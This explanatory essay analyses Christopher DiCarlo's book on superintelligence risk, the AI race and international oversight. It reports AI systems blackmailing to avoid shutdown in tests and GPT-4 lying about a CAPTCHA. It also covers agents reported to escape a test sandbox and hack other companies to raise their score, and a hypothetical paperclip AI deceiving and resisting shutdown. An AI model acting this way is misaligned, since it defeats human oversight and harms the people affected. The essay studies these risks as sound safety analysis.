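# Christopher DiCarlo's "Building a God" and the ethics of racing to superintelligence

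## Who Christopher DiCarlo is and the reasoning machine he proposed in the 1990s

Christopher DiCarlo is a Canadian philosopher and teacher of critical thinking who now works on the risks of artificial intelligence. Prometheus Books released his book *Building a God: The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the Race to Control It* in January 2025. He argues that technology companies and governments are racing to build a machine far more intelligent than any human, and that nobody knows how to control such a machine. He says an international body with the power to punish should oversee the work. He wrote the book for general readers. Three of its six chapters cover the history, benefits and harms of AI, and the rest cover what readers can do about it.

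The "god" of the title is the machine. In a 2024 interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, DiCarlo contrasted it with the gods of religion, who in the traditional story hand rules down to people. People who build a god must instead choose the rules and get something more capable than themselves to follow them. DiCarlo says he ran into this problem in the 1990s, when he wanted to build such a machine.

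### Basic terms

DiCarlo starts with narrow AI, which are systems that do one kind of task. His example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans the floor and returns to its dock but will never say it would prefer a different job. In 2024 he put all existing AI in this class. ChatGPT was already an awkward fit, since it could both draft a contract and fix a computer program.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed humans across most kinds of thinking. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every kind of thinking. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that the leading AI companies set out to make AI that can "exceed us in all mental tasks", rather than chatbots. His phrase is a fair plain-language description of superintelligence.

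DiCarlo uses the terms AGI and ASI inconsistently. Early in the interview with Jacobsen he describes AGI as "superior to humans in every way", which sounds like superintelligence. Later he treats AGI as an earlier stage and reserves the "godlike qualities" for ASI. The distinction matters because a forecast that AGI is a few years off is a forecast of godlike AI only if ASI follows soon afterwards. DiCarlo reports the view that it would, and his worries about losing control depend heavily on that view.

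Alignment means getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values and intentions. DiCarlo explains how it can fail with an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. Rick orders his spaceship to keep his granddaughter Summer safe while he is away. When a stranger bangs on the hull, the ship kills him. Summer tells it not to do that again, so it paralyses the next one. The ship follows every instruction, but with results that neither Rick nor Summer wanted.

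Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. DiCarlo distinguishes it from bias, misinformation and job losses, which he also expects AI to cause. In 2024 he thought governments were giving most of their attention to those harms and too little to existential risk.

### The OSTOK Project

In the 1990s, DiCarlo planned to build what he called an "inference machine", a computer that would draw conclusions from large bodies of information better than people can. He named the plan the OSTOK Project. An inference is a conclusion that goes beyond what one already knows but is supported by the evidence, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from its symptoms. DiCarlo thinks genius is largely the ability to see connections that everyone else has missed. A machine would presumably find many more of these connections, because it could work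 through far more information than any person.

He argued by analogy that since people build telescopes to see distant things and microscopes to see small ones, why not build "big brains" to think better than humans ever could? He mainly had medical uses in mind, including curing cancer and beating Alzheimer's disease, but he also hoped the machine would figure out climate change.

The telescope analogy fits the machine's benefits better than its risks. An astronomer who distrusts a telescope can check the image against another instrument, and the telescope doesn't act on what it shows. A machine that reasons better than its users may reach conclusions they have no good way to check. If they also let it carry out its plans, it will act on any mistake in its goals.

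DiCarlo says he saw the danger at the time. He told Jacobsen that in the 1990s he intended to seal the machine so that outsiders could not hack into it and it could not get out. In his view, whoever builds the machine should align it. If they can't align it, they need to be able to control it, and if they can't control it, they should at least be able to contain it by limiting what it can reach or affect. He also says he drafted an international accord on this kind of computing power for the United Nations or some independent organisation to develop.

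Nobody built the machine, which DiCarlo attributes to a lack of financial and political backing. He told Jacobsen what the machine was for but not how it would have worked, which a funder would probably have wanted to know first. Many reasoning programs of that period ran on rules that experts had written by hand. The methods behind today's chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of text, were a long way off, so it is hard to see what a well-funded OSTOK Project could have produced in the 1990s beyond a research programme.

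All of this rests on DiCarlo's recollection decades later. No proposal, funding application or draft of the accord from the 1990s appears to be publicly available. This matters mainly for credit, because his argument about what companies are doing now does not depend on it. If he did draft an international agreement on powerful AI in that decade, he was early, and a dated copy would confirm it.

DiCarlo acknowledges that the idea of such a machine was older than his proposal. Robert Bernstein's article, also titled *Building a God*, describes a talk to the Humanist Society of Santa Barbara in which DiCarlo quoted I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking codes during the Second World War. In 1965, about thirty years before OSTOK, Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that the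 machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good's sentence contains both the hope behind OSTOK and the worry behind the accord.

### Critical thinking, and the return to AI

After OSTOK came to nothing, DiCarlo still believed that somebody would eventually build an inference machine. He told Jacobsen that he had realised this from information theory, the mathematical study of how to measure, store and transmit information. He doesn't explain how the theory led him to this conclusion, and the connection isn't obvious, since information theory sets limits on what a channel can carry and doesn't predict what people will choose to build.

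DiCarlo gives a better argument elsewhere in the interview, which he credits to the American writer Sam Harris. If people keep making progress towards such a machine, the date hardly matters, because even fifty years would only postpone its arrival. In DiCarlo's version, if developers keep adding computing power and data to large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) and other powerful AI systems, they will at some point reach AGI. Both parts of this claim can be disputed. DiCarlo believes developers will keep going, because the same curiosity that gives people their great discoveries will push somebody to be first, but he says nobody knows whether more computing power and data will be enough.

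DiCarlo believed that someone would build the machine one day, but he thought it was at least forty years away and expected to spend the rest of his working life promoting critical thinking. His best-known book, *How to Become a Really Good Pain in the Ass*, is a guide to asking the right questions, and Prometheus published a tenth-anniversary second edition. *So You Think You Can Think*, on how to hold intelligent conversations and still get along, followed in 2020. He has also written for philosophy teachers about using humour in class. His consulting business, Critical Thinking Solutions, serves individuals, companies and not-for-profit organisations. Mitch Joel writes in *Christopher DiCarlo on AI Ethics and the Hope We Get It Right* that DiCarlo has also taught critical thinking in correctional institutions.

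The hardest part of this work for him was getting critical thinking into the schools of Ontario, his home province. He had some success with the provincial Liberal Party, which helped start pilot projects, and he was still lobbying in 2024. He wanted high schools to teach the subject as a two-week unit that would fit into any course, as a course of its own, or both. After that, he wanted it taught in elementary schools, where he thinks the teaching has to begin. He complained to Jacobsen that too few people valued the subject enough to do anything about it.

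His university posts are more modest than some introductions might suggest. Global Data Innovation's *Chris DiCarlo*, an undated biography, says he often teaches at the Life Institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, which runs courses for older adults, and was a visiting research scholar at Harvard, in the anthropology department and the Peabody Museum. A speaker's page, *Christopher DiCarlo*, has almost the same text, so the two count as one source, which DiCarlo may well have supplied. The *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, from his employer, Convergence Analysis, gives some separate support for the Toronto teaching, listing two introductory courses on AI ethics in collaboration with the university and the institute. Joel has him lecturing at Harvard during his "postdoctoral years", which is consistent with a visiting post but doesn't support calling him a former Harvard professor.

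His scholarly papers range from bioethics to the evolution of cognition. He comes to AI as a philosopher with an interest in evolution and long experience explaining arguments to the public. He has not built AI systems, and the closest he has come is his plans for OSTOK. This is a reasonable background for asking what values a machine should have and who should decide, but he relies on other people's evidence about how fast the technology will move.

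After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, DiCarlo says, he and others working on AI concluded that a very powerful system was more like four years away than forty. He offers no calculation for the figure, and later in the same interview he says other people's forecasts range from two to ten years. The four-year figure probably reflects how much ChatGPT changed his expectations.

ChatGPT probably had this effect because it was striking evidence for one of the three camps DiCarlo describes on how developers might reach AGI. That camp expects to get there by scaling up computing power, data and energy, which takes more money and hardware but no new idea. Another camp holds that an AI will never think like a human until it has a body and some experience of moving through space and time. The third wants many separate systems that share whatever any one of them learns. DiCarlo doesn't commit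 to any of the three, but a forecast of four years makes much more sense if scaling works than if researchers must first give AI a body.

DiCarlo remained interested in critical thinking when he returned to AI. The second half of *Building a God* opens with a chapter on critical thinking because he wants readers to judge the arguments about AI for themselves.

### Convergence Analysis

DiCarlo has done much of this later work at Convergence Analysis, a small non-profit think tank with people in the UK, the US, Canada and Portugal. It grew out of a collaboration on existential risk between the researchers David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain from 2017 to 2021. In March 2024 it announced its launch as a full research institution, listing DiCarlo as a senior researcher already working on *Building a God*. Biographies also give him the title of ethicist.

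The organisation divides its work into three programmes. In scenario research, it sets out ways AI development might go and assesses which policies would hold up across them. In governance research, it takes specific proposals that others have only outlined, such as a register of advanced AI chips, and examines their feasibility and possible side effects. The third programme, public awareness, is DiCarlo's, and his book and podcast are its two main listed outputs for 2024. He described the job to Jacobsen as sounding the alarm as loudly as possible, because only about 400 people were working on the problem, though he did not explain whom he was counting.

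*Building a God* is therefore partly a campaign project. Convergence Analysis calls it the largest initiative of the awareness programme so far, and spent $40,000 of its $950,000 budget for 2024 on publicity for it. The organisation's money comes from individual philanthropists and from grant-makers concerned about existential risk. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave $280,000 for work on the concentration of power and $77,000 for a conference on AI and the economy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $87,000. The organisation promoting the book thus exists to reduce the danger that the book describes, and its funders already took that danger seriously, though neither fact counts against the book's arguments.

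The post also made DiCarlo a colleague of people who were working out the details of the kind of oversight he favours. In October 2024 these colleagues and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield published a proposal for national registries of AI models. According to Convergence Analysis, the proposal informed a proposed US rule on reporting requirements for AI developers, and some of its language went into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The organisation makes these claims about its own influence in a document that also asks for donations.

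In March 2025 Convergence had nine staff and expected its money to run out that June. It needed $440,000 to reach the end of the year and another $440,000 for a six-month reserve. It survived past June in some form. Manifund's *AI Readiness Objectives for AGI Preparedness*, a crowdfunding appeal that seems to date from spring 2026, seeks $250,000 for a Convergence project to help governments prepare for AGI. The project's existing funding was due to run out in May 2026 and had paid for roughly one full-time researcher over the previous year.

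The appeal names three people on the project, but not DiCarlo. That is weak evidence about his job, because the project is policy research and his work is public education. The undated biographies still list him at Convergence Analysis. He clearly held the post when the book came out in January 2025, but it is uncertain whether he still holds it in late 2026 and whether the organisation is still operating.

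## Why "Building a God" says superintelligent AI is dangerous

DiCarlo told Jacobsen that the first half of *Building a God*, "AI and What You Should Know", covers the history, benefits and harms of AI. The second half is called "AI and What You Can Do About It".

DiCarlo's talk in Santa Barbara, which Bernstein wrote up, covered much of the same material as the first half of the book. DiCarlo listed ten benefits and ten harms. The benefits included a system called PANDA that can find pancreatic cancer at its first stage, and exoskeletons that let paraplegics walk. He had already experienced one of the harms himself, when a caller who sounded just like his son said he had been in a traffic accident. DiCarlo caught the fake by asking for his son's middle name. Existential risk was the tenth harm. Bernstein describes the fourth, "ethical mismanagement", as DiCarlo's big concern. It is the problem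 of guaranteeing the ethics of AI systems and their users.

Publishers Weekly called the book "scattered". Its reviewer complained that nearly every page has long quotations and that the chapter on ethics and critical thinking barely mentions AI. How much this matters probably depends on the reader. Anyone who has taken a philosophy course already knows that an argument needs a premise, but a reader with only a beginner's knowledge of AI on NetGalley, a site that gives out advance copies, found the book informative.

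The podcasters who interviewed DiCarlo also differed, though the remarks quoted here don't address his argument. Joel called their conversation "essential listening". Andrew Keen's show, Keen On America, compared DiCarlo in its introduction to "so many other self-styled ethicists", which is a little unfair to someone who has published on bioethics.

### What the comparison with a god adds

The builders of a superintelligence have to give it its morals, so they can't leave it to decide what is right, as a believer could with a god. They have to decide for themselves, and they don't agree with one another.

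DiCarlo also uses the comparison to a god to convey how large the gap in ability could be. He says the machine's powers would look like magic to people, and he asks whether humans are ready to be "number 2" on the planet. The same image appears in Nonzero's *What Is the God Test*, where Robert Wright describes people who say that we are building a god and should try to make it a good one.

The comparison to a god is less useful for thinking about a superintelligence's goals. DiCarlo worries that it could become "vengeful", as gods in stories often do. But according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI safety researchers constantly warn against projecting human mental traits onto machines. Many of them worry instead that a superintelligence might think so differently from humans that nobody could predict what it would do.

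### The argument in five steps

DiCarlo's argument comes out in pieces over the interview with Jacobsen. In order, it goes roughly like this:

1. If developers keep making progress as they are now, they will build AGI.
2. An AGI that can improve itself could quickly become a superintelligence.
3. Nobody knows whether people could align, control or contain a superintelligence.
4. If it gets away from them, they may not have a second chance.
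5. Therefore, the safeguards must come first.

DiCarlo supports the first premise mostly with AI's past successes. People said that a computer would never play chess very well, and then one beat Garry Kasparov. Computers later won at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and at Go, a board game with far more possible moves than chess. He also mentions the "AI winters", periods of a decade or so in which earlier booms collapsed. The winters are a good reason to keep the "if" in this premise. The publisher's description of the book nearly drops the "if" by calling AI that surpasses human intelligence "not just possible, but inevitable".

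### Technoselection

The second premise is about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a stronger one. DiCarlo calls what would then happen technoselection. *Machine Evolution*, in Humanist Perspectives, gives the fullest account of it and compares it with two older kinds of selection.

In natural selection, the environment determines which traits spread. Giraffes with longer necks reach more leaves and have more offspring, so over many generations necks get longer. In artificial selection, people choose the traits they like, which is how they bred corgis and Great Danes from wolves. They do something similar with machines. Phone buyers preferred touchscreens to keypads, so manufacturers stopped putting keypads on most phones. In technoselection, machines choose what the next machines will be like.

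DiCarlo calls this process Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A giraffe that stretches for leaves all its life won't have taller calves as a result, but a machine could work out what it lacks and build that into its successor, without waiting for a lucky mutation. This is why DiCarlo told Jacobsen that technoselection is "immediate".

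However, *Machine Evolution* also describes ordinary manufacturing as Lamarckian, since engineers keep what worked in the last model and fix what didn't. So technoselection is new because a machine does the engineer's job, not because its inheritance is Lamarckian. How much this speeds up development depends on how much of the job the machine can do.

"Immediate" also seems too strong. Even a brilliant designer has to train and test its designs, which takes chips, electricity and time. If each generation took three months to train, the tenth would arrive after two and a half years. That would be extremely fast, but people would have some time to notice. A machine might find ways to shorten the training, though nobody knows by how much. A version of the article on a web forum opens by calling its findings tentative, which seems right.

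Rapid improvement is only dangerous if the machines get better at the wrong things. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that they will, because natural selection among AI systems will give them the drives of evolved animals, such as self-preservation, dominance and the hoarding of resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, find this unconvincing. They say that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it matters how much someone directs it. For example, dog breeders who wanted obedient animals mostly got them.

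Technoselection is directed too, so DiCarlo can't simply borrow Hendrycks's conclusion. But a machine would direct it, and that machine might not care about obedience to humans. The result would depend on the first such machine's goal. A well-aligned machine would presumably try to build well-aligned successors, though it would face the same alignment problem as its makers. Technoselection could therefore spread a bad goal very quickly, but DiCarlo still needs another reason to think the goal would be bad.

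DiCarlo may also place the danger too late in AI's development. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry discusses the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who think AI capable of evolving might be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. If they are right, safeguards introduced only when AGI arrives will miss some of the risk.

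### Control, and whether there is a second chance

On the third premise, DiCarlo compares the heads of AI companies to the showmen who put King Kong in chains. Each believes he can make Kong behave. DiCarlo replies that nobody has evidence for this, because nobody has ever had to control something far more intelligent than themselves.

DiCarlo considers one way to make the job easier. Developers could build many specialised AGIs, each superb at one task, such as planning a trip to California, and unable to do anything else. He calls these "AGI angels", as opposed to a single "AGI god". But he says that sooner or later somebody will want the convenience of one machine that does everything, and will combine the specialised systems.

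The fourth premise is his answer to people who say we could always unplug the machine. By the time anyone thought of it, the machine might already be running in satellites or electrical grids and have planned for the attempt. In Santa Barbara he imagined it sending a bee-sized drone to make someone drive off a bridge.

But Bernstein also reports DiCarlo saying that the best hope is a survivable disaster, one bad enough to serve as a warning. Such a disaster would give humanity a second chance, so the two claims fit together only if the warning comes from a weaker system, before superintelligence arrives. The speed of self-improvement is therefore very important, because there will probably be accidents to learn from if AI takes years to get from AGI to superintelligence, but there may be none if it takes days.

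A reader can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. They might think that it's impossible to design useful safeguards for a machine that doesn't exist yet, or that the delay would do more harm than good. DiCarlo needs to add that some safeguards would work and are worth waiting for.

### Two routes to disaster

DiCarlo describes two ways in which a superintelligence could harm people without anyone intending it. (He also worries about people who do intend harm, such as a government that orders an obedient machine to shut down another country's power grid.)

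One danger DiCarlo describes is that a machine follows a badly specified command. His main example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI is told to make paperclips as efficiently as possible. It makes excellent ones, and everyone is pleased until it starts to run out of raw materials. Nobody has told it to stop, and human bodies contain material it could use. Still following its command, it may then deceive people, and eventually kill them, to make more paperclips.

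The spaceship that Rick told to "keep Summer safe" fails in the same way, and it also shows why a bad command is hard to fix by adding exceptions. Summer ruled out killing, so the ship moved on to paralysis. She could have ruled that out too, but she would have had to think of every unacceptable method before the ship used it. DiCarlo is equally doubtful about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which he thinks a superintelligence would get around at once.

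A machine could understand what people want without caring about it. This answers a common objection to the paperclip example, that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would understand that nobody wanted so many paperclips. It probably would, but its goal would still be to make them. A fairer objection is that the example assumes a single goal with no limit on it. Developers don't have to build AI like that, and today's chatbots, which learn from an enormous range of human writing, don't obviously have any such goal. The example shows that misalignment could be fatal, but not how likely that is.

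The other route is that the machine becomes conscious and refuses orders. DiCarlo asks whether a machine that was aware of itself and its situation would let people turn it off. Publishers Weekly objected that in the book AI might gain consciousness "by means unspecified", and this is a real gap. The article *Machine Evolution* points out that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings, so a machine might be conscious in a way quite unlike ours. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that only brains can be conscious, but it doesn't explain how a machine would become conscious.

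Fortunately for DiCarlo, he doesn't need consciousness to explain why a machine might refuse to be turned off. The paperclip machine can't make paperclips while it is off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from reaching the switch, whether or not it is aware of anything. DiCarlo comes close to saying this himself in Humanist Perspectives' *Artificial Intelligence and Humanism in Action*, an essay from 2025. He writes that AI systems in controlled tests have resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and that GPT-4 lied to a human worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. He says that none of these systems is conscious. (The exact wording may not be his, since he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite that half of the essay in a mixture of his own style, Carl Sagan's and Christopher Hitchens's.)

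These tests support DiCarlo's case better than anything he says about consciousness. They show that AI systems can behave this way in situations that researchers set up, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. According to Bernstein, DiCarlo said in Santa Barbara that it had already happened in all large language models, but a handful of examples can't support that claim.

Consciousness would still matter to how we treat an AI. DiCarlo told the same audience that a conscious machine might feel pain and need rights. If so, switching it off, the most obvious safety measure, might wrong the machine.

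### The argument from uncertainty

DiCarlo repeatedly says that nobody knows what will happen, and he thinks this is a reason for caution. He told Jacobsen that, taking all the estimates and forecasts together, the chance of harm to humankind is between 5 and 20%. Even if it is only 5%, he says, we should take it seriously and try to get it as close to zero as possible.

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 5% chance that all of them die is an expected loss of 400 million lives. A safeguard that reduced the chance from 5% to 4% would save 80 million lives on average. With these numbers, it would be absurd to ignore the risk just because the catastrophe probably won't happen.

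But the calculation depends on which outcome has the 5% chance, and DiCarlo calls it "some nasty stuff". If he means an accident that kills 10,000 people, the expected loss is 500 lives. Such an accident would still be worth preventing, but that risk wouldn't make AI the most important problem in the world.

It's also unclear where the figures come from, because DiCarlo doesn't name a survey or a forecaster. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk, so any such number is somebody's judgement, and different people may be judging different outcomes over different periods. The range also can't include everyone's view. In the same interview, DiCarlo describes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as certain that the machine will kill us all, and the investor Marc Andreessen as not worried at all. And if nobody has any idea what will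 happen, it is hard to see how anyone could know that the risk is at least 5%. He would do better to claim only that nobody has shown the risk to be negligible, which is enough for his argument.

DiCarlo ranks the control of AI above climate change, nuclear annihilation and world hunger, which Publishers Weekly thought hyperbolic. He puts it above nuclear weapons because they do nothing until a person uses them, whereas a superintelligence could act by itself. That is a reason to think AI would be harder to control, but ranking these problems also requires probabilities, and his are too vague to justify the order he gives.

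He also leaves out the deaths that AI could prevent if it came sooner, although he expects it to help cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A one-year delay would then have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost, since 60 million is 0.75% of 8 billion. A ten-year delay would lose 600 million lives, more than the 400 million expected deaths from a 5% risk of extinction.

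If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of deaths, delaying it by ten years would result in 60 million more deaths, and the delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. These calculations include only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to that should accept much longer delays.

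"Better safe than sorry" is good advice when the risk is 5%, but how long to wait depends mostly on how much safer each year of delay would make us. DiCarlo doesn't estimate that.

### How he wants readers to judge claims about AI

In the fourth chapter, DiCarlo teaches what he calls the ABCs of critical thinking. A is for argument, which means asking whether the premises support the conclusion. B is for biases, your own and other people's. C is for context, the background and circumstances of a claim. He then introduces ethical theories so that readers who think some use of AI is wrong can say why.

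One claim to test with this method is that companies should build superintelligence because it could cure cancer. The argument depends on an unstated premise, that there is no safer way to get the cure. DiCarlo's favourite success story, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, casts doubt on that premise. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. In his talk, DiCarlo said that scientists knew about 194,000 protein structures before AlphaFold and now have more than 200 million. If narrow systems can do this much for medicine, it isn't obvious that anyone needs to build superintelligence.

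The companies making the claim are biased because they stand to profit from it, and someone with a sick relative will badly want it to be true. DiCarlo has biases too, since he once hoped to build a machine to cure cancer, and his job at Convergence Analysis was to raise the alarm about such machines. The context includes who would control the machine and whether anyone has worked out how to keep it safe.

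The ethical theories can lead to different conclusions. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest good for the greatest number, would compare the lives saved with the expected loss and might decide to go ahead. Someone who starts from rights would object that the companies are risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. DiCarlo seems very sympathetic to this objection, since he often says that the public has a right to know and should have a say. A virtue ethicist would ask what a person of good character would do, often by looking for a mean between two extremes, which here might be recklessness and a timidity that lets people die of curable diseases. This approach describes the problem well but doesn't show where the mean is.

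The chapter is therefore, at least in principle, more relevant to AI than Publishers Weekly acknowledged. The ABCs are good at exposing missing premises, but much less helpful when two people agree on the facts and disagree about how much risk it is acceptable to impose on others.

### Which values to give the machine

DiCarlo distinguishes the ethics that should guide AI developers from the ethics they should put into the AI. For both, he suggests starting with the golden rule, which he says appears in some form in every religion. He told Jacobsen that the machine wouldn't want to harm itself, and therefore shouldn't harm others.

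By DiCarlo's own standards, this argument lacks the premise that the machine should treat others as it would want them to treat it. Even with that premise, the golden rule works best between beings who want similar things. A person can use it because other people also dislike pain and want to go on living. A machine might not mind if somebody switched it off, copied it or rewrote its memory, so it could follow the rule and still do horrifying things to people.

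A plain rule against harm avoids this problem but has others. Surgeons have to cut people open to help them. Rick's ship harmed a stranger to protect Summer, and "do no harm" gives no guidance when every choice will hurt somebody.

Autonomous weapons, which DiCarlo includes in his list of existential risks, are the hardest case for a rule against harm because they are built to harm people. A government that builds them will either leave the rule out or make an exception for enemies, and someone then has to decide who counts as an enemy. The governments with the most powerful military AI may be the least interested in the rule.

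DiCarlo knows that it is difficult to program values into a machine. Publishers Weekly thought his criticisms of proposals to do so were sound, particularly his questions about who decides which values count and what acting on them would mean. The reviewer complained that he doesn't offer a better alternative. This is fair if the alternative has to be a better set of values for the machine, since the golden rule raises the same two questions. Most of his proposals would control the machine from the outside, by sealing it off, limiting what it can do, and above all giving an international body the power to stop the people building it.

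## The race to build superintelligence and his plan for international oversight

DiCarlo wants an outside body to have that power because he doesn't expect the builders to stop on their own. The first company to build a superintelligence could make a fortune. He told Jacobsen that people are also afraid of China, Iran or North Korea getting there first, and that defence agencies are racing alongside the technology companies. Each builder also believes it can keep a superintelligence under control.

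That belief may matter less than he thinks. Anthropic considers AI potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. In an explanation quoted by Lawfare, it calls its decision to build AI anyway a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. A lab can make that bet while being quite unsure that it could control the machine, as long as it thinks the other labs would do worse, and every lab can think so even though they can't all be right.

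### Why no lab slows down alone

Suppose two labs each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and higher is better. Each cell lists Lab A's result first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

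Neither lab is making a mistake, so explaining the danger to them won't help much, but a penalty for racing would. If a lab lost 2 points for racing, the 4 in the table would become 2 and the 1 would become −1. Each lab would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did.

This also helps explain why DiCarlo signed a 2023 open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, even though he didn't expect a pause. A pause that every lab joined might have been better for everyone, but the letter set no penalty for ignoring it, so no lab had much reason to go first. The letter could still draw public attention to the danger.

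### Why states might prefer to hold back

States may be in a better position than the two labs. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. They don't defend these assumptions. They try to show that anyone who accepts them should oppose the race. (Corin Katzke was DiCarlo's colleague at Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman was at Oxford.)

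They begin with the risk of war. A military advantage over a nuclear power is only decisive if it defeats that country's nuclear deterrent. China or Russia would therefore see a nearly finished American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the machine was ready. Better security doesn't solve this, because rivals who can't steal the research have more reason to attack. If they can steal it, they keep up and the race gains nothing.

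A race also makes superintelligence harder to control. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, because gradual progress would give other states time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden leap leaves the least time to work out how to control the result. Even if the winner managed it, whoever commanded the superintelligence would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. That would make a coup much easier, so an American victory might end American democracy.

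Once states count these dangers, the payoffs change. In Katzke and Futerman's example, two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state now prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, since 10 is more than 2, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. The states can cooperate without punishing each other if each is confident enough that the other will hold back.

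If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above one in nine. This threshold is very low, which supports their claim that inspections could be far from perfect.

However, the confidence a state needs depends heavily on the payoffs. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, which seems closer to what a "decisive military advantage" would mean for the loser, a state needs to be about 58% confident. If the lone racer gets more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and no amount of confidence is enough.

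A government that trusts its own engineers may well think that winning is worth the risk. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the US thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If it put its own chance of failure at 25%, it would hold back. So DiCarlo is probably right to keep telling people that nobody knows whether they could control a superintelligence, because a government's decision to build one can depend on how likely it thinks it is to lose control.

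Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. But an argument about national survival doesn't directly apply to companies racing for revenue. Even if two governments wanted to hold back, each would still have to restrain its own labs.

### The accord, part by part

DiCarlo drafted his accord in the 1990s, alongside the OSTOK Project, and described it to Jacobsen in a few sentences.

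Every country has to join the agreement, because one outside it could host the labs that other countries had restricted. The members would then be in the same position as a lab that slowed down alone. But if the agreement can't start until every country has joined, any government can block it by staying out. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. That treaty may still have been worth having, but an agreement on superintelligence could fail completely if one capable country stayed out.

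The members would then register their work, so that everyone knows who is building what and where. They would have to be transparent about it and accountable for it. A body that can "exact punishment" would shut down the work of any company, agency or country that went too far too fast. DiCarlo doesn't say how far is too far, or who would measure it.

DiCarlo's colleagues supply much of the missing detail on registration in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024). They propose that developers tell their national government each advanced model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, how they protect it from theft and how it performed in tests. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The threshold for registration would be high enough to exclude the models of 2024 but low enough to include the next generation.

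Developers who failed to register would pay a fine set as a share of their annual turnover. The precedents in the proposal include Pfizer's $2.3 billion fine for promoting drugs for unapproved uses, which was 4.6% of its turnover. But McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers to enforce registration. Any business that used an advanced model would have to check that it was on the register, so makers of phones and search engines would have a strong reason to refuse unregistered models. This would keep the government's costs low.

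For DiCarlo's purposes, the proposal has two large gaps. It deliberately includes no licences, so the register's officials couldn't refuse a dangerous model. Developers would also have to register a model only before releasing it, but the accident DiCarlo fears could happen in the laboratory. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A lab could have such an accident with a model it had never released. An army that built a model for its own use also wouldn't need phone makers to buy it.

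### Who would run it

Joel describes DiCarlo's proposal as a kind of "Geneva Conventions" for AI, or an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for algorithms. These are quite different models. The Geneva Conventions are treaties that protect wounded soldiers, prisoners and civilians in war, and they mostly leave enforcement to governments. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it can't close a plant by force. DiCarlo's body would have to be considerably stronger than either.

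He wrote the accord for the UN or some independent organisation, but he has doubts about the UN. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives some reasons for such doubts. It compares a UN-led project to build AGI with one led by a coalition of countries. The coalition would be more feasible and less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council, where the US, China and Russia can each veto a decision. But it would have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, whose exclusion could restart the race.

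In *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, Bullock (2025) tries to bring the UN, governments and companies into one institution. Convergence Analysis lists the report among its own work. The Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) summarises a $15,000 grant for the idea. It describes a partnership between the major labs and a coalition led by the US, the EU and China. The UN and the IEEE, a professional engineering association that writes technical standards, would house the partnership together.

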